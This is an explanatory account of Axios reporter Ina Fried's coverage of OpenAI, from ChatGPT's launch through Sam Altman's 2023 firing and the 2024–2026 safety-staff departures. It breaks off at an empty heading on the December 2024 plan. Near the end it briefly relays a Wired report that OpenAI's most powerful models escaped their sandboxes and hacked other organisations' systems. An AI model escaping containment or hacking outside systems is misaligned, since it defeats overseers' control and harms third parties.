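# Ina Fried's Axios reporting on OpenAI, from ChatGPT to corporate restructuring

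## Fried's beat at Axios and her first reports on ChatGPT, 2022–2023

Ina Fried is chief technology correspondent at Axios, an American news company that publishes much of its reporting in short email newsletters. Axios hired her in January 2017, and she has covered OpenAI since it released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before joining Axios, she spent a decade at the technology site CNET, covering subjects including Microsoft and Apple, and then covered the mobile business at All Things Digital and Re/code, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Ina Turpen Fried*. Roush (2017), in *Axios Media hires Ina Fried as chief tech correspondent*, relayed her description of the job as picking out the technology news that people outside the industry need to care about and explaining why it matters.

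Fried's daily newsletter, Axios Login, first went out on 13 March 2017. Axios, which would later sign a commercial deal with OpenAI, renamed it AI+ in July 2023 to mark its growing attention to artificial intelligence. In the last Login, sent on 14 July (Axios, 2023), Fried looked back at good calls and misplaced enthusiasm. Bill Gates had warned of a pandemic in the first issue, but he had also talked up virtual reality, and Login had given a lot of space to 5G networks that had yet to change much. She said that writing about technology meant tempering her love of it with an awareness of its pitfalls, and her first reports on ChatGPT show both.

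### Who owned OpenAI and who controlled it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money but would limit their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that belonged to the charity.

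The charity's board kept control of OpenAI LP despite the investment. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

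Microsoft became OpenAI's partner in 2019 and its largest investor, adding $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI LP owned a majority of OpenAI LLC and Microsoft owned a minority, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The charity's board therefore controlled OpenAI LLC through OpenAI LP.

Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* explained that the board could dismiss the chief executive, as it did in November 2023. The board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had no seat, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentions no way for an investor to remove a director. Ten months before the firing, in a special issue on ChatGPT from Axios (2023), Fried's colleague Dan Primack thought this distance suited both sides,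 because Microsoft got the technology without responsibility for its ethical problems and OpenAI got billions without having to clear its decisions with Microsoft's committees. In October 2025, a public benefit corporation replaced the capped-profit arrangement, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

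### The "scary good" report

ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. OpenAI put it online for anyone to try. Former director Helen Toner said in 2024 that the company had not told the board in advance. Fried's report, headlined "New AI chatbot is scary good", led the issue of Login that Axios (2022) sent to subscribers on Monday 5 December.

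The report follows Axios's house format, Smart Brevity. Axios HQ, which promotes the format to other organisations, says the average reader's attention lasts 26 seconds, so it tells writers to open with what is new and why it matters. Everything else goes into bullet points with bold labels, such as "Yes, but" for the objection, "Between the lines" for interpretation and "Zoom in" for detail. Fried writes under "Why it matters" that ChatGPT shows off AI's power and fun and could make life difficult for everyone, before she names the company that made it.

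The effect of this layout on a complicated story is clearest under "Yes, but", where Fried had four bullets. She wrote that the most advanced AI programs can be "confidently wrong", and that ChatGPT can tell a convincing story about a war between Ohio and Indiana that never took place. In "nightmare scenarios", she wrote, people might use such programs to flood the public with authoritative-sounding text supporting conspiracy theories and propaganda. She also reported Altman's claim that some of the refusals users call censorship are attempts to stop the bot from presenting false information as fact. The layout gives equal weight to the invented war, which the bot had already produced, and the flood of propaganda, which people feared, with no sentence between them on how likely one is to lead to the other.

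Critics of the format have made a similar complaint. Tedium (2022) found that many Axios bullets follow no internal logic. A journalist who had worked with a similar template at Politico objected on the blog Outside the Beltway that the labels force reporters to say why a story matters and what comes next even when it is minutes old. Here, though, the labels arguably helped, because they put the objection to ChatGPT a few lines below the praise in its first week, when many people were just enjoying it.

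Fried based her verdict on little evidence and was open about it. She had given ChatGPT a few tasks on the Sunday. It wrote a flattering rap about her and an article about itself that summarised its abilities well enough but showed no knowledge of Axios' style. The longer website version, Axios' *New AI chatbot is scary good* (2022), describes one more test, in which she asked for a performance review of her editor. The bot said it did not know him, then supplied generic praise that she thought she could have handed in without anyone noticing. That result bears on one of her worries, that bosses and teachers would struggle to tell who had done the work. She also relied on early users' posts and on public comments, including a warning from Soumith Chintala, co-creator of the AI programming tool PyTorch, that he was unlikely to trust ChatGPT with tasks that need predictability.

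Fried does not include the Ohio–Indiana war among her own trials. *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star* (Lopez, 2022) attributed it to other users three days later, so the example was probably already circulating. The phrase "confidently wrong" also has an earlier source. Axios (2022) used it in the Login of 2 December, reporting from an event at Stanford University where the researcher Percy Liang said that a system without an answer should admit it rather than make something up. That item was about AI systems in general, and Fried applied the warning to a product that anybody could now open in a browser.

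The strongest evidence of harm in the issue appeared outside Fried's article, in a note at the top of the newsletter. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many of them looked right but were wrong. Fried's source was The Verge.

### Who wrote the reports that followed

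Website copies of Axios articles often carry no byline, and a newsletter that opens in Fried's voice may lead with someone else's work, so authorship has to be inferred from other evidence. The 5 December report is written in the first person. The next day's Finish Line, another Axios newsletter (2022), named Fried as the reporter, as did a colleague in Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022). The colleague added that Fried worried about ChatGPT not identifying its sources, a concern that appears in neither version of her article.

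The same check shows that Fried did not write several of the gloomiest pieces. On 19 December, Login led with a "doomsday scenario for truth", in which critics feared that trust would collapse under endless authentic-seeming text. Axios (2022) credited it to Scott Rosenberg, the managing editor for technology. While Fried was on leave in February 2023, Rosenberg (2023) wrote an issue of *Axios Login* calling chatbots the next misinformation nightmare. He also wrote the six-month retrospective of June 2023, according to the newsletter version (Axios, 2023), though the website copy is unsigned.

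Fried's own pieces from these months are less enthusiastic. In January she reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where executives were asking whether ChatGPT could cut their costs. New York City's schools had just blocked it, and she suggested the ban might be as futile as keeping calculators from students. On 24 January, in Login (Axios, 2023), she and Ashley Gold predicted that businesses would combine such tools with their own data, that regulation would speed up around the world, and that the hype would "get crazy".

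In that issue she also corrected her December test. A reader, Chris Pulsifer, had given ChatGPT fuller instructions and got a convincing imitation of Smart Brevity in about 15 minutes. Fried wrote that her first attempt had failed because she had not told the bot enough. The failure was partly due to her prompt, so verdicts based on a few prompts should be treated with caution. The imitation also showed the older problem of factual errors. It said that ChatGPT had learned from "over 8 million web pages", a figure that belongs to GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, and Axios printed it without comment.

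### Which of the harms came about

Confident errors by AI tools were already causing harm in December 2022, and they still are. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote about real victims of false answers. That May, a judge rebuked an American lawyer for filing a ChatGPT-written brief that cited invented cases. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) acknowledged that the tools may invent less than before, but argued that the remaining errors are harder to catch because they appear in polished, mostly accurate text. Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley, told Axios that developers tune these systems for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

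That article reported that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth. It also reported that Benj Edwards, an AI reporter, had lost his job earlier in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up. Edwards already knew about the problem in 2022, when the website version of Fried's report quoted him, then at Ars Technica, warning that OpenAI might have invented history's most convincing and dangerous liar.

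Fried reported worries about ChatGPT in schools, and within weeks schools were acting on them. Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* that the country's largest school district had blocked the app on its devices and networks, against the advice of some experts. Later that month, OpenAI offered teachers a program to detect machine-written text. Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, warned in Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023) that the program made mistakes in both directions. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creator releases new tool*, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 20 of a class's 100 essays were machine-written, it would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the other 80. OpenAI withdrew the program on 20 July 2023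 because of its low accuracy, according to a note on OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

Fried was right that teachers' work would get harder, and the proposed remedy did not work. How much students have cheated or failed to learn is a separate question. The 2026 Axios article includes limited evidence from the Yale School of Medicine, where first-year students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. They generally maintained the quality of their notes, but 21% thought the tool might reduce their ability to learn to write good ones. That figure reflects students' opinions about learning in one course and doesn't measure cheating.

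The propaganda scenario remains the least settled of Fried's worries. It depends on people using the software to deceive, while the errors Axios collected in 2026 came mostly from people who had trusted it. Those errors confirm her sentence about society struggling to tell truth from fiction only in part, because they show people being misled without anyone intending it.

### How many people were using it

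OpenAI counted more than a million sign-ups in ChatGPT's first five days. For *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), Pew Research Center surveyed 10,701 US adults from 13 to 19 March and found that 58% had heard of ChatGPT, but only 14% had used it for entertainment, learning or work. Rosenberg's June retrospective cited the 14% and added that even this was faster adoption than that of the iPhone or the web browser.

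By February 2026, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share was 61% among those under 30 and 19% among those 65 and over. Pew's yearly figures had risen from 18% in a later 2023 survey to 23% and then 34%, but Pew changed its question in 2026, so the latest increase is less certain than the overall trend.

OpenAI's own counts are worldwide and have grown faster. The company reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, which Axios published first, as Willison (2024) noted. It had 900 million by late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion by 2 November. The investment research firm Sacra attributes the latter figure to OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry.

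## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. By the end of the following Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back. Fried reported on the firing, the staff revolt and the deal that ended it. She also wrote or co-wrote two articles about the board's reasons. Both relied on thin evidence, but they can be checked against later documents and testimony.

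### From the firing to the deal

The board said it had removed Altman because it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no examples, and OpenAI would not comment further, according to Axios' *Sam Altman ousted as CEO of ChatGPT parent OpenAI in surprise move*. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as OpenAI's president, a job he quit within hours.

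Brockman then posted his version of events on X. Fried presented it as his account and built her Axios report, *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*, around the full text. Brockman wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, texted Altman on Thursday night asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 pm and four minutes later sent him a link to another call, where Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. By Brockman's account, most managers found out afterwards, but Murati had known since the night before.

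Microsoft learned of the firing only a minute before the public, according to a person familiar with the situation. The next morning's Axios AM, another Axios newsletter, credited that detail to Fried. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its distance from the board, which Dan Primack had thought convenient for both sides in January, left it without a warning or a vote. The one-minute figure comes from a single unnamed source, but the law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated the firing, found that the board had given key stakeholders no advance notice.

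Over the weekend, talks about bringing Altman back failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman would join Microsoft to head a new research unit. On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow him unless the board resigned. Axios reported that about 745 of roughly 770 employees (97%) had signed by Tuesday morning. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

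The letter was strong evidence that staff supported Altman, but it said little about his candour because the board had not shown employees its case. Many of them also stood to lose money. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of that week's coverage, quotes the analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball, who wrote that OpenAI had been about to arrange a share sale at a valuation above $80 billion. Key employees' stakes would have been worth $10 million or more.

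In Tuesday's newsletter, Fried wrote about Nadella, who had told CNBC and Bloomberg that Microsoft wanted changes to OpenAI's board and structure whatever happened to Altman. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg. Axios headed the item "Microsoft looking like a winner". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, disagreed. He argued that Microsoft had been better off on Friday morning, when it took most of OpenAI's gains and could still distance itself from the chatbot's embarrassments. The eventual deal gave Microsoft less than the headline suggested. OpenAI kept its staff, and Microsoft got a nonvoting board observer.

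OpenAI announced that deal at 1 am Eastern time on Wednesday 22 November. Fried reported for Axios that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. The other members were Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever left the company the following May. A source said the agreement also provided for an independent investigation of the events behind the firing.

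### The Lightcap memo

On Saturday 18 November, while the board remained silent, Fried and her colleague Scott Rosenberg published an internal memo by Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. The website copy of Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* is unsigned, but *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* credits them both. Lightcap told staff "definitively" that the board had not fired Altman over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

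Lightcap could fairly report that he knew of no financial or safety scandal, but he was not a director and could not know definitively why four other people had voted as they did. He began his memo by writing that Friday's announcement "took us all by surprise", and that managers had since spoken to the board several times to understand its reasons. He was therefore passing on, a day later, what managers had gathered from the board. He also had a motive to reassure anxious staff, and in the same memo he promised them that OpenAI's position was "extremely strong".

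His wording was also gentler than the board's. Both sides can be at fault in a breakdown of communication, but the directors blamed Altman. They told staff on Sunday night that his behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, according to a New York Times report relayed in Dawn's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten exodus in support of ex-CEO* (2023). On Monday, Shear also denied that Altman had been fired over safety. But Shear was offered the job of running OpenAI only that day, so he too was relying on what others had told him.

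Fried and Rosenberg printed the whole memo, so readers could find the line about surprise. But their opening sentence included the denial and the breakdown in communications, not the surprise. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), a timeline of the week, repeated the denial and also left out the surprise. By Tuesday Fried was citing the memo alongside a new source's account of the board's reasons. The two accounts agreed, but the managers and the source may both have been repeating what the same directors had told them.

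### The account of the board's thinking

The new source appeared in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, published on 21 November. The website copy has no byline, but later citations name Fried as its sole author. Her report on Altman's return the next morning also repeats a detail from it, that the board had expected a campaign to reinstate him but not that so many employees would join.

Fried's source, described as a person familiar with the board's thinking, said a majority of directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid with them. According to this person, neither a single incident nor a recent leap in AI capability had prompted the firing. The directors saw their main job as the safe development of increasingly capable technology, and believed they could not do that job if they could not trust what Altman told them.

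That morning, Axios co-founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen had given a different explanation in Axios AM, describing a battle at OpenAI between "ethical true believers" on the board and "profit-and-progress activators" like Altman. The Information had connected the firing with arguments among staff over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. On 22 November, a day after Fried's article, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that might threaten humanity. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

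Fried's account came from one person, who was probably sympathetic to the directors and spoke while investors were attacking them, and it gave no example of anything untrue that Altman had said. Other reporting offered some support. Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, published by 20 November, also described directors who found Altman dishonest but had no single grievance, though the two reporters may have shared a source. Business Insider's Kali Hays reported two explanations that Sutskever was said to have passed on to staff: Altman had given two people the same project, and had given two directors different opinions of an employee. Staff found these unconvincing. A week after Altman's return, the lack of detail still unnerved some of them, according to Semafor's *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman's return*.

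### What investigators and witnesses said later

In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's investigation. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing and that the board's original statement had described its reasons accurately. It concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. Fried's source had been right on the main points, and Lightcap had been largely right, although he had been in no position to be certain.

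WilmerHale criticised the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that the directors had the power to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board, which still included D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his seat. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

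The review is better evidence than anything Fried had in 2023, but it has limits. WilmerHale worked for a committee of the board formed to bring Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary, which does not identify which statements the directors had stopped believing. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report, but that none came out.

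Toner gave examples in May 2024, in an interview with the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her accusation that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to fire him.

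Toner lost her board seat, and Hetzner acknowledged that her remarks, taken alone, could look like sour grapes. But she was one of the four board members who decided to fire Altman, so unlike Lightcap, she knew the reasons firsthand. She rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Farrow and Marantz reported that before the firing, Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages at the board's request, using internal messages, documents and photographs. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of misrepresenting facts to managers and directors, particularly about safety. The dossier shows that the directors had more than a general feeling of unease, although it was assembled to make a case against Altman and is not a neutral record. Readers of Fried's article could have gathered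 only that the directors were uneasy. Her description of the board's reasoning as "more personal" than a dispute over AI did not indicate that senior colleagues had put complaints in writing.

Some of those colleagues later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with the company, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman to try to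 save the company from destruction.

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In the Lightcap memo, managers surprised by Altman's dismissal had declared their full support for Murati as interim chief executive, but she had her own complaints about him. Toner, in video testimony, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fried's source had said much the same two and a half years earlier.

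Altman disputed the accusations on the witness stand, saying he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He conceded there had been "misunderstandings" with the board but denied trying to deceive it, and he criticised its handling of his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. The witnesses agree that several people close to Altman had stopped trusting him, but it remains disputed whether he meant to mislead them.

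### Whether trust and safety were separate reasons

In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). WilmerHale drew the same distinction. The distinction holds if "safety" means a dangerous product or an alarming discovery, since later evidence gives little reason to think either caused the vote.

The distinction between honesty and safety is harder to keep given what the directors distrusted Altman about. In her 2024 interview, Toner said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relayed one case that Farrow had described. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the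 panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If this account is accurate, the complaint concerned both honesty and safety, because directors cannot judge whether a model is ready for release if the chief executive misreports what its reviewers decided.

Fried's source had already connected the board's distrust of Altman to safety, saying that the board could not oversee the safe development of AI without reliable information from him. Sutskever had made a similar argument on the day of the firing, when he told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Fried's opening obscured this connection by attributing the firing to distrust rather than a clash over AI development. On the evidence now available, the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, partly over what he had told them about safety.

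### What Altman told Axios after his return

OpenAI completed the arrangements for Altman's return on 29 November. It promised a committee to oversee the review of recent events and a stronger governance structure that users, staff and partners could trust. Altman told Axios that improving this structure was the new board's "highest priority", and that the questions under consideration included whether a nonprofit should keep controlling the company. Nonprofit control had allowed four directors to fire him twelve days earlier.

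## Safety researchers leave and OpenAI plans a new structure, 2024

OpenAI's new board did not publish a plan for the nonprofit's future until 27 December 2024. By then several of the company's leading researchers had left, including both heads of the team that worked on controlling future AI. Little of Axios' coverage of the departures can be attributed to Fried with certainty, because the lead items in AI+ are unsigned and Scott Rosenberg wrote at least one of the website reports.

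### The end of the superalignment team

OpenAI formed its superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This stops working once the answers are too complex for people to judge, so the team was looking for methods that would still work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years.

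Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. In a farewell quoted by Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AGI safely. Altman said the parting was very sad. Jakub Pachocki, the research director, became chief scientist.

Two days later, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) called Sutskever OpenAI's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. The evidence was his vote to fire Altman, which he had soon regretted, rather than anything he said when he left. The item also said fears of AI escaping human control looked "increasingly far-fetched" as people got used to the limits of the available tools.

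Leike did complain, writing on X on Friday 17 May that his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for computing power, and had found it harder and harder to get its research done. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) noted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

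OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Rosenberg pointed out that Google and Meta had made similar changes and given similar reasons. Critics of these reorganisations thought that safety work needed a dedicated team to get resources and a say in decisions. Leike's experience only partly supports them, because he had a dedicated team and still ran short of resources. Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it had been promised. Neither of Axios' two website reports on the team's end mentioned the promised 20%, which would have helped readers judge Leike's complaint.

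Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On Saturday he and Greg Brockman wrote that they did not yet know when new models would reach the company's "safety bar", and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Neither man addresses the complaint about computing power in the passages quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Axios thought the departures might be a sign of a larger divide within OpenAI, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over its strategy of moving fast.

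On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. His new team would pursue much the same research as he had at OpenAI, studying how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge, whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, and how to automate alignment research.

### Equity in exchange for silence

Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements in the same week as Leike's resignation. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the business that vested, or became theirs, as they worked. When they left, the company asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote in a letter to Altman that the promise lasted for life and that former employees who broke it would lose all their vested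 equity. The people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work could therefore lose years of earnings by talking about it.

Altman apologised for the provision and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out. He also said he had not known about the provision, but his signature later turned up on documents containing it. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing former employees from the agreements.

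AI+ covered the affair on 29 May. Axios' *Altman adopts the Zuckerberg playbook* (2024) compared Altman to Mark Zuckerberg, who had spent years apologising for Facebook's mistakes while the company pressed on. Its example was that OpenAI had announced a new safety committee and the training of its next big model at the same time. The comparison understates what former employees gained, since they could now criticise the company without risking their equity. Axios also blurred the issue by calling the contracts "non-disclosure agreements". Those protect confidential information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

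### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names. Kevin Roose reported on the group in the New York Times that day. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

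They asked companies to make four commitments, which VentureBeat printed in full. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbade criticism over risks, or withhold vested pay from critics. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would also let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected. If these channels failed, companies would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks.

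Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted the letter's requests about open criticism and retaliation but left out the other two, including the one that dealt directly with OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI told Axios that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by directors and safety leaders. Neither the hotline nor the committee gave employees the route to regulators and outsiders requested in the letter.

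The next day, Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* (2024) predicted that the letter would be as ineffective as one from March 2023 that had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. But the two letters made different requests, and a company could accept all four of the 2024 requests without slowing down. Axios argued more convincingly that tens of billions of dollars were already committed to faster development and that signatures alone would not change that. It also acknowledged that dissent had persisted at OpenAI and that one open letter, in which nearly all the staff demanded Altman's return, had worked.

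Fried interviewed Helen Toner on stage at an Axios event in New York that day. Toner urged people to think about "civilization-scale bad outcomes" more broadly than films about killer robots suggest, according to Axios' *Helen Toner* (2024). Two days earlier, Axios had written in *AI safety's partisan battlefield* (2024) that "AI safety" could mean preventing a runaway machine, misinformation or discrimination, and that Elon Musk and his allies used the term to mean removing limits on what AI could say.

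### Schulman, Murati and Brundage

By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April. Fortune (2024) listed eight departures that year besides those of Sutskever and Leike. One was the co-founder John Schulman, whose stated reasons for leaving did not suggest a protest.

Schulman announced in August that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). Altman thanked him publicly. In February 2025 Schulman moved to the startup that Mira Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI. Fried appears to have written little about his exit.

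Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned on 25 September 2024, after six and a half years, to make time for her "own exploration". Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left the same day. Altman said that the three had decided independently and amicably. According to Hetzner's *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024), he also conceded that the changes were abrupt. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) noted that the New York Times had reported that Murati played a "pivotal role" in Altman's firing, and that she had called the claim an attempt by the old board to scapegoat her. Axios also listed Pachocki's promotion to chief scientist among the day's changes, although he had succeeded Sutskever in May.

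A week later, Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) covered these exits as part of a story about products winning out over safety. The evidence of disputes came from other outlets. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal concerns that it needed more testing, and Fortune had described a fierce argument over whether o1 was ready. OpenAI responded that GPT-4o had rated only "medium" on the company's own risk scale and that hundreds of millions of people had since used it safely. None of this shows why Murati, McGrew or Zoph left, and neither does Murati's later testimony that Altman had sometimes deceived her.

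Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready they were for AGI, left in October. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely, be less biased and work on policy across the industry. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also encouraged people to work there. OpenAI moved most of his team into other groups and said it was confident he would raise the quality of policymaking, according to NBC DFW. Fried seems to have given his departure little attention too.

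Of the five best-known people to leave, only Leike publicly blamed OpenAI's neglect of safety. Polite departures in May are harder to interpret because the exit agreements threatened former employees' equity, but OpenAI had withdrawn that threat well before Schulman, Murati and Brundage left.

### Departures and dissent in 2026

Some of Brundage's projects had gone to Joshua Achiam, who was building a "mission alignment" team. Achiam left in August 2026, as did Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose exit the Financial Times reported. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, had left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered these exits alongside those of other executives before an expected stock market listing. One unnamed source called the wider changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming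 leaders. The article did not include the safety staff's own reasons for leaving, so it does not show whether they left in protest.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

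These people left when the technical worries looked more concrete than in 2024. Axios relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was reorganising the teams responsible for aligning its most powerful models just after those models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems. This makes the dismissal of loss-of-control fears in AI+ two years earlier look premature, though it is still far from an AI destroying humanity.

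The view in AI+ of what researchers could achieve had also changed. Fried and Mills's (2026) issue *AI's rebellion phase* led with an article by their colleague Maria Curi, who wrote that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence at OpenAI and its rivals. Their scarce skills, which had earned some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, made them hard to ignore. Employees told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Brockman had also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

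The employees had an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI said it ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Curi also cited political backlash and safety incidents as reasons for executives to adapt. The day before the issue went out, OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### The plan of December 2024

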